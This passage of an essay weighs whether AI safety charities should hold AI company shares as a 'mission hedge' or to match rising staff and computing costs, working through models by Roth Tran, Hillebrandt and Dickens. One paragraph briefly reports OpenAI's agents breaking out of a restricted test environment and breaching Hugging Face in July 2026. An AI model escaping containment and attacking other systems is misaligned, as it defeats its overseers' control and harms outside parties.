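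Getting the direction wrong is worse than getting the size wrong. If money matters three times as much in the slow case, the 83% holding does as much damage as losing 34% of the endowment. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, a question posted to a forum for effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good), suggests that the direction may be wrong for AI, since AI shares could collapse in the futures where advanced AI goes badly.

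In the example, the organization spends everything at once, as in Roth Tran's model. Under a 5% payout rule, an endowment of 150 pays out only 7.5 a year, compared with 5 without the hedge. If fast progress leaves only a few years for safety work to make a difference, the organization would have to abandon its payout rule to get most of the hedge's benefit.

### How hedging differs from betting on AI shares

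Mission hedging requires only a belief about when the charity's money will do the most good, so it can make sense even if AI shares are fairly priced. Many people who recommend AI shares to donors make a different argument, that the shares are underpriced because other investors underestimate AI. They may be right, but that would be just as much a reason for a malaria charity to buy them.

Mission hedging can justify buying shares that are expected to lose money, which an investor interested only in returns would not buy. Suppose the AI shares in the example return +40% if progress is fast and −60% if it is slow, an average loss of 10%. The best holding is then 62.5%, which gives a budget of 125 if progress is fast and 62.5 if it is slow. The organization has 6% less money on average than if it had bought no AI shares, but the hedge is still worth as much as a 5% larger endowment. The organization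 should buy some AI shares unless the average loss reaches 20%.

Press coverage has blurred the distinction. Benefits Canada's *Time to Double-Down on Bad Companies?* described Roth Tran as recommending highly profitable companies so that investors could spend the proceeds on fighting them. But a hedger cares about when a company does well, so a firm that was equally profitable in every future would not work as a hedge, even if it were a good investment.

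Both arguments can apply, since the formula has a separate part for each, but they need different evidence. An organization that says AI shares are underpriced is claiming to know more than professional investors. The hedging argument rests on a claim about safety work, which the organization ought to understand better than investors do.

Some people also defend owning shares as a way to influence the company from inside. This too is separate from hedging, and it rarely justifies a large holding. Roth Tran notes that under the American rules then in force, anyone who had owned $2,000 of a company's shares for a year could put a proposal to the other shareholders. Roth Tran's 2015 draft recounts that the animal rights group PETA bought $2,274 of shares in the marine park company SeaWorld in April 2013 to gain this right. A hedger needs a large stake but no votes. Roth Tran suggests that a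 charity worried about its reputation could use stock options, which can gain value with the share price without making the charity an owner.

### Hillebrandt's extension to other causes

Roth Tran was writing about foundations that fight a particular industry. Hillebrandt's *A generalized strategy of ‘mission hedging’* (2018) extended the idea to almost anyone trying to prevent something, including individual donors, governments and international organizations. Animal welfare groups could own shares in meat companies, and donors worried about AI could own shares in the technology companies that might speed it up. The International Monetary Fund, which is supposed to promote high employment, could invest in companies whose products might put people out of work.

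His main example is a climate charity with $1 million to invest. An ordinary portfolio earns $50,000 whether warming is mild or severe, which are equally likely. Fossil fuel shares earn $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe. He assumes that $1,000 buys 10 years of healthy life if warming is mild and 100 if it is severe. With fossil fuel shares, the charity earns $35,000 on average, 30% less than with the ordinary portfolio, but buys an average of 3,050 healthy years instead of 2,750.

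That result depends on money being much more effective under severe warming. If it were only four times as effective, the two portfolios would do equal good, and below that the hedged portfolio would do less. Hillebrandt gives no evidence for his factor of ten.

Hillebrandt also proposes a way to divide money between causes. A donor who wants to spend 60% on animal welfare, 30% on risks from technology and 10% on global health would invest in meat, technology and tobacco companies in those proportions, then give each cause whatever its investments earned. If tobacco did well, global health might end up with 15%. Stock returns would in effect serve as a forecast of each problem's size. He acknowledges that such a forecast is only a starting point, because a donation may not do more good just because the problem has grown. One reader went further, noting that a growing industry could also become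 harder to fight.

Hillebrandt sets conditions that Roth Tran's model mostly assumes. The market has to be efficient, meaning that other investors would readily have bought the shares if the charity had not. Buying shares in a large listed company probably meets this condition, but being the first to fund a new tobacco product does not, because the product might not otherwise have existed. This distinction matters for funders who backed Anthropic in its first rounds, whatever they do with the shares now.

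He also prefers companies that cause the harm over companies whose profits only tend to rise with it. Sales of medical devices may rise when people are sick, but also when people are healthy and rich. Roth Tran is less strict and suggests a tobacco-related medical device company as a possible substitute for tobacco shares, though she expects it to be a weaker hedge. Similarly, a safety organization could own shares in companies that supply the AI industry to avoid a direct stake in the developers it evaluates.

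Hillebrandt applies the same reasoning to careers. Someone worried about AI could work at a leading AI company and be able to blow the whistle if it were about to do something dangerous. This is a much looser use of the idea, because the employee gains access and influence rather than money. The employee may also speed up the company's work.

### The cost of an undiversified portfolio

The most important correction to Hillebrandt's argument came from Jonas Vollmer, who adapted the climate example to AI in a July 2021 comment on *A generalized strategy of ‘mission hedging’*. He assumed that if powerful AI was close, AI companies would return 20% a year for ten years and money would be ten times as useful. If it was not, they would return less than the world stock market. He kept the average return on AI shares at or below the market's, because "otherwise we're just making a bet on AI". Under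 these assumptions, the hedge was as good as an extra 2% return every year.

Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for donors, replied that this ignored how volatility reduces the compound return, which is the return an investor accumulates over several years. A portfolio that gains 60% one year and loses 60% the next has an average return of zero, but it turns 100 into 160 and then into 64. The compound return approximately equals the average yearly return minus half the square of the volatility.

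Dickens assumed that the world market has a compound return of 5% and a volatility of 15%, and that a portfolio of AI companies has the same average yearly return but a volatility of 30%. Adding 1.1% for the market's volatility gives an average return of 6.1%. Subtracting 4.5% for the AI portfolio's volatility leaves it a compound return of 1.6%. Over ten years, $100 would grow to about $163 in the market and $117 in the AI portfolio. With this correction, Vollmer's gain of 2% a year became a loss of 1.1%.

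Hillebrandt answered that as few as fifty randomly chosen stocks provide most of the benefits of diversification. Dickens pointed out that fifty stocks chosen because they all depend on AI are much less diversified than fifty chosen at random. He is surely right, and a stake in a single developer is even less diversified.

The correction makes the best hedge smaller but doesn't remove the case for one. Vollmer compared an endowment entirely in AI shares with one entirely in the market, and few safety organizations would consider the former. When Dickens calculated the best mixture a few days later, he got 8.2% in AI shares and 91.8% in the world market. He called his inputs fairly arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on them. If money were 100 times as useful when powerful AI was close, even the undiversified portfolio would be as good as an extra 24% a year. The two-future example already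 accounts for volatility, because large swings reduce expected logarithmic value. That is why a 100% holding in the table is as bad as losing a fifth of the endowment when need is equal.

### Other donors' portfolios

The value of an extra dollar also depends on how much everyone else is spending. *When to diversify?* measures the benefit of a hedge as an additional return, equal to the correlation between the investment's return and the good a dollar does, multiplied by the volatility of each. If the correlation is 0.3 and the volatilities are 30% for the shares and 20% for the good a dollar does, the hedge adds 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 1.8% a year.

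The correlation can easily be negative if other donors to the same cause own the same shares. When the shares rise sharply, those donors have more to give, the best projects find funding quickly, and an extra dollar achieves less. An extra dollar achieves more after a crash, because everyone's budget falls at once. The article recommends that most donors avoid whatever the others own. It was first drafted in 2022, before FTX collapsed that year and ended a large source of effective altruist funding.

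In the two-future example, suppose a small organization works in a field whose funders together would have three times as much to spend if AI progress is fast. The extra funding would already meet the extra need, so another dollar would do equal good in both futures, and the organization's best holding of AI shares would fall from 83% to zero. If the funders would have five times as much, the organization should hold assets that gain value when AI shares fall.

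## Does mission hedging work for AI progress?

AI shares work as a mission hedge only if they do unusually well when AI progress is unusually fast, and only if an extra dollar of safety funding does more good at those times. The charity must also be able to sell the shares and spend the money soon enough to matter. Based on the available numbers, a modest holding would probably help slightly if AI safety donors owned no AI shares, but they already own a great many.

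### Dickens's model

The most thorough test so far is Michael Dickens's *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* (2022). It models donors who sell a little of a legacy asset, such as shares in a company they founded, and must choose what to buy instead. They can buy a diversified portfolio with the best available return for its risk, or a hedge asset, such as a basket of AI companies, that earns less for its risk but tends to rise with AI progress. The model calculates which purchase adds more expected value.

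Whether mission hedging works for AI progress depends on how the value of a dollar changes with that progress. Dickens compared safety research to drawing ideas from an urn. If advanced AI is far away, somebody else would probably draw a crucial idea later, so drawing it now makes little difference. If advanced AI is close, few draws remain and each one matters more. He therefore assumed that the value of a dollar rises in proportion to AI progress, but admitted he had "basically made up" the function.

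He also needed to know how much AI progress varies from year to year, because there is little to hedge if progress is predictable. He tried three proxies.

| Proxy for AI progress | Data | Yearly volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of US industries | 66 industries, 1973–2013 | 17.6% to 19.9% |
| Scores on AI benchmarks | 1985–2019 | 15.4% |
| Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive | Forecasting site Metaculus, to April 2022 | 4.3% to 8.9% |

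The revenue figures rest on the most data but have the least to do with AI, and the forecasts are the reverse.

Finding a good hedge proved difficult. Between 2008 and 2021, semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI benchmarks, where 0 means no link and 1 means the two always moved together. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had a correlation of 0.15, so chip shares were hardly a better hedge than the whole market. Dickens concluded that a simple hedge portfolio would reach 0.3 at best and a carefully built one perhaps 0.5. At 0.3, AI progress accounts for only 9% of the variation in the portfolio's returns.

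With these inputs, the hedge usually lost. When the volatility of AI progress was 20%, the hedge beat a portfolio of global shares and bonds if the correlation was at least 0.25. The required correlation rose to 0.3 at 15% volatility and 0.5 at 10%, and below 10% no plausible correlation was enough. Dickens also compared the hedge with a diversified portfolio tilted toward cheap shares and recent winners, which he expected to earn more than the first portfolio, and the hedge never beat it. In another model, where wealth grows until AI transforms the world, ordinary investing won for every plausible set of inputs. Overall, he estimated a 70% chance that AI safety donors should not shift their next dollar into a hedge.

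Much of this result comes from Dickens's assumption that donors could borrow to bring either investment up to a volatility of 30%, about twice that of the world stock market. Borrowing raises the expected return on the global portfolio from 5% to 12%, but raises the hedge's only from 7% to about 8%, because the hedge is already volatile.

A safety organization with salaries to pay could hardly invest like this. By Dickens's figures, a well-diversified portfolio run at that level of risk would have lost about 85% at worst in the Great Depression and about 70% in the 2008 recession. He accepts that investors who cannot borrow should probably hedge, and that exception surely covers most charities. But part of the hedge's advantage in that case is unrelated to AI, because the hedge consists entirely of shares, while the global portfolio also contains bonds, which earn less. A charity could get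 about the same expected return as the hedge from a world stock fund, with less risk.

### Why the 2% estimate came out higher

In 2021 Dickens corrected Jonas Vollmer's estimate for volatility, which turned a gain of 2% a year into a loss. This correction explains only some of the disagreement between the two models.

The larger difference is in how much the need for money varies. Vollmer assumed that money would be ten times as useful if powerful AI was close. Dickens's highest estimate of volatility, 20% a year, implies that a dollar is worth about 3.5 times as much after a decade of fast progress as after a decade of slow progress, where fast and slow mean one standard deviation above and below the expected rate. His lowest estimate implies a factor of only 1.3. A factor of ten would require a volatility of about 36% a year, nearly double his highest estimate.

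Vollmer also assumed the link that Dickens tried to measure. So does the two-future example in the previous section, where AI shares always rise 60% if progress is fast and fall 60% if it is slow. Suppose instead that they rise in 65% of fast futures and 35% of slow ones, which is a correlation of 0.3. A dollar is still worth three times as much if progress is fast. Its average worth is then 0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 1 = 2.3 when the shares rise and 0.35 × 3 + 0.65 × 1 = 1.7 when they fall, so the charity should choose the x that maximizes:

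½ × 2.3 ln[100(1 + 0.6x)] + ½ × 1.7 ln[100(1 − 0.6x)]

The best x is 25%, down from 83%, and the benefit shrinks much faster than the holding does.

| Correlation between AI shares and AI progress | Best holding | Value of the hedge, as extra endowment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 14.0% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 3.2% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

At Dickens's correlation of 0.3, an organization with $100 million would put $25 million into AI shares for a benefit worth $1.1 million. If it lost even a little credibility or a few donors by owning the shares, the hedge would not be worth having.

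### Have AI shares tracked AI progress since 2024?

Dickens's data may understate the link today. His benchmark data stop in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. When he wrote, the companies doing the most AI research were giants such as Google, whose share prices depended mainly on other businesses. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that Anthropic is the first exclusively AI company to go public.

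A hedge needs shares that beat expectations when AI progress does. AI shares and AI progress have clearly risen together over several years. Anthropic's value, for example, rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to nearly $1.5 trillion on 23 November. But any two things that rise steeply will look related, and a single boom is close to a single observation of whether shares and progress beat expectations together.

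Over months, the link between AI progress and AI share prices looks weak. *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026) reports that four companies in the AI supply chain, Nebius, Sandisk, Micron and CoreWeave, each lost more than 35% of their value in July 2026. October was worse, with the largest AI and chip companies losing about $5 trillion in value from 6 October while 625 other large US companies gained about $1.3 trillion, according to 金融界's *美股AI股十月蒸发5万亿美元 中期选举后“黄金窗口期”能否重现？* (2026) ("US AI stocks lose $5 trillion in October").

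Reporters' explanations for the October fall have little to do with how fast AI was improving. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* mentions high valuations and the cost of financing data centres. EconoTimes' *Semiconductor Index Drops 6.7% as Nasdaq Slides on AI Spending Doubts* (2026) describes investors who doubted that the spending would pay off. In November, Tangermann added a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia and the election of lawmakers who oppose data centres. All of these can halve the value of a charity's AI holdings while AI improves as quickly as before.

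The October figures weaken one of Dickens's findings, because chip shares are no longer interchangeable with the whole market. They fell 15.7% in eight trading sessions while the S&P 500 hardly moved, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). This makes them a purer bet on the AI industry but not on AI progress, since much of what now moves them separately from the market is news about debt, politics and profits.

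The hedge fund Situational Awareness has come close to testing the idea with real money. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it in 2024 to invest in companies that would benefit from rapid AI progress. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that the fund lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, so it must have multiplied its investors' money more than fivefold by the end of June. A charity invested in the fund would have lost about two thirds of its investment between June and September, although the need for safety work had not fallen nearly as much.

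Borrowing made those swings much larger. When AI shares fell in July, the fund's banks demanded more cash, and it had to sell all its listed shares. A charity that owned similar shares without borrowing would have lost less and could have waited for a recovery.

The correlation may well be higher than 0.3 over five years and lower over six months. The five-year correlation matters more to an endowment that spends slowly, but an organization that would need the money within months of a breakthrough has to rely on the six-month one.

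### Does money do more good when AI shares are high?

The case for mission hedging assumes that donations are needed more if AI progresses faster. Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, has defended his own holdings partly by making this argument about his giving. The assumption is plausible for technical research, which has to produce results before the systems it concerns are in use. If those systems come into use sooner, the research has to be done sooner, which usually means paying more people at once.

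Progress could also be too fast for money to help. The hedge works only if AI progress surprises investors early enough for donors to sell, make grants and get results before AI becomes dangerous. Dickens thought a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from useful to overwhelmingly powerful with little warning, was 70% likely. In a comment under his essay, he started with a 70% chance of a slow takeoff, though he considered that figure too high. He multiplied it by a 50% chance that the takeoff would be slow enough for donors to spend most of their money, which gave 35%.

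Even if there is time to spend it, extra money may achieve less when progress is fast. Suppose AI goes well only if researchers finish a certain amount of work before it arrives. If rapid progress makes that target unreachable, an extra dollar could make the difference only when progress is slow. Donors who are very pessimistic about rapid AI progress should therefore choose investments that do well if progress is slow. Dickens considered this model and set it aside because its results depend almost entirely on guesses about how much research is enough.

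The need for safety work might also rise when share prices fall. The Next Web argues that a fall in AI valuations would cut the budget for auditing AI just as the case for auditing grew stronger. It gives little evidence, but the events of July 2026 are suggestive. That month, AI infrastructure shares collapsed, and OpenAI's agents broke out of a restricted test environment and breached the AI company Hugging Face. Redwood Research's chief scientist and two METR researchers then spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating. Coefficient had awarded Redwood's grant the previous November, so the fall in share prices did not leave Redwood short of money. An organization waiting for a donor to sell AI shares that month might have run short.

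Whether the need for safety work falls with AI share prices depends on why prices fall. If AI progress has stalled, safety work is less urgent and the hedge has worked, because the charity loses money when it needs less. If cheaper competitors have reduced profits, or lenders have stopped financing data centres, the models may be as dangerous as before. A serious accident could both lower share prices and increase the need for investigators.

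In *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*, Todd (2024) judged that a 50% fall in AI shares might add a couple of years to his estimate of the time until transformative AI, but he did not think it would greatly change how much the world should spend on AI safety. If he is right, a crash could halve the field's funding while its needs stayed roughly the same.

Todd also expected a crash to make advocacy harder, because people who had warned about AI would look like alarmists who fell for a bubble. Some campaigners for limits on AI predict the opposite, because they expect AI companies to lose political influence and become easier to regulate. If the campaigners are right, a dollar spent on advocacy would do the most good just after a crash.

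Reversing the needs in the two-future example shows how much depends on this dispute. If a dollar matters three times as much when progress is slow, the expected value of the work is:

½ ln[100(1 + 0.6x)] + ½ × 3 ln[100(1 − 0.6x)]

At x = 0, the derivative is ½(0.6 − 1.8) = −0.6, so even the first dollar of AI shares makes the organization worse off, and it should own none. A holding of 20% would do as much harm as losing 6.5% of the endowment. The ideal holding is −83%, which means betting against AI shares.

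An organization that is unsure which version is right should own much less AI stock than either version alone might suggest. Suppose it is 70% confident that need is three times greater when progress is fast, and 30% confident of the reverse. If AI shares track progress perfectly, its best holding is 33%. If the correlation is 0.3, the best holding is 10%, and the hedge is worth only about 0.2% of the endowment. At 50% confidence, the best holding is zero whatever the correlation.

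The case for hedging therefore seems strongest for organizations that mainly do technical research, provided they have time to spend the money. It is weaker for those that investigate incidents or campaign, since their busiest periods may not coincide with high share prices.

### Selling the shares in time

Shares that rise at the right moment don't help a charity that can't sell them. Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. Asked before Anthropic's listing whether he had managed to take any profits out of the company, he replied that illiquidity was a big constraint on his giving, and that on very short timelines his policy "does not work too well".

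This is a serious concession, because the hedge is meant for short timelines. A donor with a billion dollars of shares can't use them to fund an emergency programme if the shares can't be sold.

Anthropic's listing removes part of the objection, because the shares now have a public price and holders who are free to sell can raise cash the same day. But lockups still prevent many people who promised shares to charity from using them, and the OpenAI Foundation's stake remains unlisted.

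A public listing also doesn't speed up the grantmaking and hiring that follow a sale of shares. If a donor waits six months for a lockup to end and three more to choose grants, and the recipients then take six months to hire, the work begins 15 months after the shares rise. The recipients could save much of that time by preparing to expand in advance, but they would need money for this before the hedge paid out.

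Private shares could sometimes be sold before the listing. When Situational Awareness ran short of cash in July, it offered stakes in private companies, including Anthropic, and Faber reported that possible buyers were interested. But the fund was selling after AI shares had crashed, and a seller who needs cash quickly in a falling market can seldom get a good price. A mission hedger hopes to sell in a boom, when buyers should be easier to find.

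Holders of publicly traded shares are also exposed to swings in investor sentiment. Anthropic shares fell soon after their debut, and the listing "failed to revive investor enthusiasm for the sector", according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). A charity that has to sell on the day its lockup ends must accept that day's price, which may have little to do with the state of AI. Selling in stages over a year or more would reduce this risk but delay spending.

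### When donors already own AI shares

As the previous section explained, a hedge is worth less to a charity when other donors to its cause already own the same shares.

Todd pointed out in 2024 that many AI safety donors' wealth rises and falls with AI shares. He expected other investments to fall too in an AI crash, which might halve these donors' capital. Such a crash would not be unusual. Nvidia's shares fell 60% in 2022, and when Todd wrote, option prices implied about a 15% chance that they would lose more than half their value within a year.

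The exposure has grown since then. In *Most donors get risk wrong* (2026), Lewars, who advises major donors, warned that if AI valuations crash, most of effective altruism's funding will crash at once, just when a donated dollar is worth the most. Lewars urged people expecting money from AI companies to diversify, but many have been reluctant. When Anthropic let its staff sell shares, buyers could not get as many as they wanted because employees chose to keep theirs.

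If a critic's estimate of Good Ventures' Anthropic stake is right, AI shares make up about 59% of its portfolio, or about 39% if Dustin Moskovitz's roughly $10 billion of personal wealth is included and contains no AI shares. Both are well above the 25% that is best in the two-future example with a correlation of 0.3. If every funder in the field held 39%, a dollar would do 19% more good after AI shares fell than after they rose, and if every funder held 59%, it would do 55% more. The 19% and 55% figures already allow for need being three times greater when AI progress is fast.

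In 2022, Dickens assumed that almost nobody was deliberately hedging AI and gave the hedge asset a starting share of zero in his model, which he acknowledged was too favourable to hedging. This assumption is now out of date, because the next wave of donations is likely to come mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI equity. Even if AI shares now track AI progress better than he expected, this new money could easily weaken the case for hedging by more than the better tracking strengthens it.

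The field's exposure is uncertain, because much of the promised wealth may never reach safety work. But a small organization can tell whether its own income would fall with AI shares without knowing the exact figure for the field. In the earlier example, an organization lost 17.5% of its income when its main funder's AI shares halved. A reserve of 35% of its annual budget, held in cash or short-term government bonds, would cover that gap for two years. If the organization had held the reserve in AI shares instead, the same crash would have shrunk the reserve too.

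## Do a safety organization's own costs rise with the AI industry?

A safety organization might want AI shares even if its work is equally valuable whether AI advances quickly or slowly. If researchers and computing get more expensive when the AI industry booms, the same income pays for less work. The organization could offset this by holding assets that gain value when its own costs rise, which is called cost matching. Unlike mission hedging, cost matching doesn't require a view about when safety work matters most, only evidence about whether the organization's costs rise with the AI industry.

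*Institutional Investor* compared Roth Tran's mission hedging to the way corporate pension plans buy bonds whose durations match the lifespans of their retirees. The comparison fits cost matching better than mission hedging, because a pension plan hedges what it owes. In *Optimal Investment Strategies for University Endowment Funds*, the economist Robert Merton applied the idea to universities and concluded that one purpose of an endowment is to hedge against unanticipated changes in costs. An organization that expects pay to rise by 5% can budget for the increase.

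### How large would the holding be?

Suppose the same organization, with its $100 million endowment and $5 million yearly budget, spends 70% of that budget, $3.5 million, on things whose price depends on the AI industry. Suppose also that these prices rise 40% as much as AI shares do, a pass-through of 40%. If AI shares rise by 50%, the AI-linked costs rise by 20%, or $700,000, and the same work costs $5.7 million a year.

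At a 5% payout, the endowment has to grow from $100 million to $114 million to cover costs of $5.7 million a year. If it held $28 million in AI shares, a 50% rise in their price would provide the extra $14 million. The share of the endowment that must be in AI stock for gains to match the rise in costs is the AI-linked share of costs times the pass-through, or 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%.

| Pass-through | Extra yearly cost if AI shares rise 50% | Matching holding |
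|---|---|---|
| 40% | $700,000 | $28 million |
| 10% | $175,000 | $7 million |
| 3% | $52,500 | $2.1 million |

Overestimating the pass-through can leave the organization with a shortfall when AI shares fall. Suppose it holds $28 million in AI shares and the true pass-through is 10%. If the shares halve, its budget falls by $700,000 but its costs fall by only $175,000, leaving a gap of $525,000, or about a tenth of the budget. Employers rarely cut salaries, so pay may rise with AI shares but not fall with them, in which case the organization has to cover the whole $700,000.

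The pension comparison also fails in one respect, because a pension plan owes its retirees a fixed amount, while a safety organization can respond to higher costs by doing less. If each doubling of the budget adds the same value, as in the earlier two-future example, cost matching has no value. When prices double, an extra dollar buys half as much work. But the organization is also doing half as much in total, so each additional piece of work is twice as valuable, and the extra dollar does as much good as before.

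Cost matching therefore helps only if cuts hurt more than that, for instance because a testing team below a certain size can't run a test at all. One formula that penalizes cuts more heavily sets the value of the work at −1 divided by the amount of work. With that formula, the best holding in the 40% case is about 14%, half of the full match.

### Researchers' pay

Staff are usually the largest cost. *CLR Budget 2024*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a British research charity, allocated $2.15 million to employees and $0.25 million to computing, together 64% of its $3.75 million total. Not every employee could get a job at a frontier developer, so 70% is probably high for an organization like this one.

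Industry pay is much higher than nonprofit pay. In *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, Kabir (2026) calculated from the company's prospectus that its average employee costs $106,920 a month, or about $1.28 million a year. METR, a nonprofit that competes for some of the same people, advertised a base salary of $285,548 to $503,116 for technical staff, with the possibility of much more for exceptional researchers (METR, 2026).

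On its *Careers* page, METR promises base salaries competitive with those of top AI labs, but as a nonprofit it has no shares to offer. AI developers can offer shares, which make a job offer more attractive as the company's valuation rises, even if the salary stays the same. Muppidi reported in *OpenAI’s Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars* that OpenAI's stock-based pay grew more than fivefold in one year.

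In a fundraising appeal, METR said that hiring is its main constraint and that fundraising limits hiring to some degree, "especially given the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering".

METR's advertised salaries have nevertheless risen far more slowly than AI valuations. In November 2025 METR offered senior researchers $257,795 to $450,885, and the range in its 2026 listing is about 11% higher. Anthropic's valuation rose 427%, from $183 billion in September 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) to $965 billion by late May 2026 (Futurum, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). Dividing 11% by 427% gives a pass-through of less than 3%. However, METR first posted the 2026 listing in March. If the salary range dates from then, the fairer comparison is with February's valuation of $380 billion, which gives a pass-through of about 10%.

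This estimate is crude because it relies on two advertisements for slightly different jobs. It also leaves out the candidates who turned METR down, which reduces the work METR can do but doesn't raise its spending. Pay may also take more than a few months to catch up with valuations. But a pass-through of 40% would have required METR to raise its pay by 43%, even based on the smaller rise in Anthropic's value, and METR did not raise pay by anything close to that.

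An organization may also have to pay more because it needs scarcer skills. In August 2026, METR advertised pay of $402,048 to $578,583 for a *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* to investigate incidents inside frontier developers. Misbehaviour by AI agents created the need for that job, and could just as well do so in a year when AI shares fall.

### Computing

Safety organizations buy computing in two main ways. They rent GPUs, the chips that run AI models, by the hour, or they pay a developer for each token (a fragment of text) that its models process.

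GPU rents have risen steeply in 2026. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz reported that the rent for Nvidia's B200 chip rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later, with jumps around the releases of major AI models. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* ("AI chip shortage makes even Nvidia's older H100 scarce"), reports that it had reached $6.75 on the same trading platform, Ornn, by 7 September, and that the rent for the H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by 22% in a month to $3.28.

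H100 rental prices are volatile and hard to measure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a median advertised rent of $3.53 an hour in mid-October, 29% above what customers were paying. Rents can also collapse, and Latent Space's *$2 H100s* describes an earlier glut in which they did.

Token prices, by contrast, have fallen while Anthropic's valuation has multiplied. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, one of its best models in 2025. AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives prices a third lower, $10 and $50, for the newer and better Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. It also notes that Anthropic had cancelled a planned price rise for a cheaper model.

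Prices fall far faster for a given level of ability. Cottier estimated in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that the price of running a model that reaches a fixed benchmark score drops between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. An organization that studies the abilities models had last year should therefore pay less for computing, whatever happens to AI share prices.

Testing the newest models, however, is getting more expensive because the tests keep growing. Cottier expected thorough and timely evaluation of frontier models to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one academic leaderboard spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine sets of tasks. Running every test eight times to check that the results are reliable would cost about $320,000, or 6.4% of the $5 million budget in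 the example. Researchers can shrink older question-and-answer tests 100-fold or more without changing how models rank, but they can shrink tests of AI agents only 2- to 3.5-fold.

AI may also replace some of the staff time that safety organizations pay for. METR's cyberforensics job includes building AI tools to sort through incidents with tens of thousands of actions, too many for people to read in full. If such tools improve fastest when the industry is booming, the cost of an investigation could fall while researchers' salaries rise, which would weaken the case for matching. So far, METR seems to be using the tools to take on larger investigations rather than to employ fewer people.

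### Free tokens and access to models

Some organizations don't pay for all the tokens they use. METR, for example, uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies for evaluations, research and engineering. It does not publish what they would have cost.

As long as developers give METR free tokens, a price rise costs it nothing. The financial risk is that a developer stops providing them and METR has to pay full price or run fewer tests. AI shares are a poor hedge against this, because a developer could withdraw the tokens whether its shares were rising or falling. Enough unrestricted money to pay for the most important tests at list price would protect METR better.

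Money can't always buy access to unreleased models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that testers often share one connection with a usage cap, and sometimes get days instead of weeks to test. Developers grant this access voluntarily, so a tester whose endowment had doubled would still face the same cap.

### Which shares would match which costs?

A basket of AI shares matches a safety organization's costs only roughly, because pay and computing costs depend on different companies. Pay seems most closely tied to the valuations of the developers that compete for researchers, so a stake in those developers is its natural match. However, a safety organization is also most likely to be judging those companies. Even this match is loose, because a company can bid up pay with money from its other businesses. Muppidi reported that OpenAI signalled pay rises after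 Meta hired away some of its researchers, and Meta can fund such hires from its advertising business.

Computing costs depend more on chipmakers and cloud companies, whose shares raise fewer conflicts of interest for an organization that evaluates models. But computing was only 7% of the Center on Long-Term Risk's budget. Even if its computing costs rose one-for-one with chip and cloud shares, a matching holding would be 7% of an endowment. The percentage would be higher for an organization that mainly runs tests.

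The cloud company Nebius is a small example of such a match. On 17 September it announced that its on-demand GPU prices would rise by 17% to 21%, and its shares rose more than 9% in early trading, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* ("GPU rental up as much as 21%"). A 20% increase would add $200,000 to a customer's $1 million yearly bill. The customer would have needed about $2.2 million of Nebius shares for that day's gain to cover the first year of the increase, and about $44 million for a 5% yearly payout from the gain to cover it indefinitely.

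Over a longer period, AI shares tracked GPU rents less closely. Nebius shares fell more than 35% in July, yet B200 rents were 36% higher in September than in April. After AI shares crashed in October, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that B200 rents were still rising in late November. A charity that bought these shares just before either drop would have had to pay higher rents from a smaller endowment.

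### Income that already rises with AI shares

Merton also showed that two universities with similar goals and endowments may need very different portfolios if their other income differs. The organization in an earlier example got 70% of its income from a foundation with half its assets in AI shares. If the foundation changes its grants in proportion to its wealth, the organization's income changes by 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of any percentage change in AI share prices. That exposure is more than the 28% needed to match costs at a pass-through of 40%, and five times the 7% needed at a pass-through of 10%, so on cost-matching grounds the organization should own no AI shares.

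Funders can also cover these costs directly. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists a $600,000 grant from Coefficient Giving in July 2026 for Epoch's computing budget, separate from $22.7 million of general support in October.

The argument for matching is stronger for organizations that decline money from the AI industry. METR says on its *Why donate?* page that it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It therefore competes with those companies for staff without sharing in their employees' new wealth, although some of its other donors may own AI shares.

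### Alternatives that need no shares

A long computing contract fixes the price, so it protects an organization from price increases whatever happens to AI share prices. An organization that runs eight of Nvidia's H200 chips all year uses 70,080 GPU-hours. That costs about $315,000 at Nebius's old on-demand price of $4.50 per GPU-hour and about $378,000 at the new price of $5.40, so a one-year contract at the old price would have saved about $63,000.

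However, the organization still has to pay if rents fall or a better chip comes out. Such contracts may also be hard to get when they are most useful. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a market in early 2026 with high prices and almost nothing available. A one-year contract is probably the sensible compromise for a small organization, since it limits a mistake to one year.

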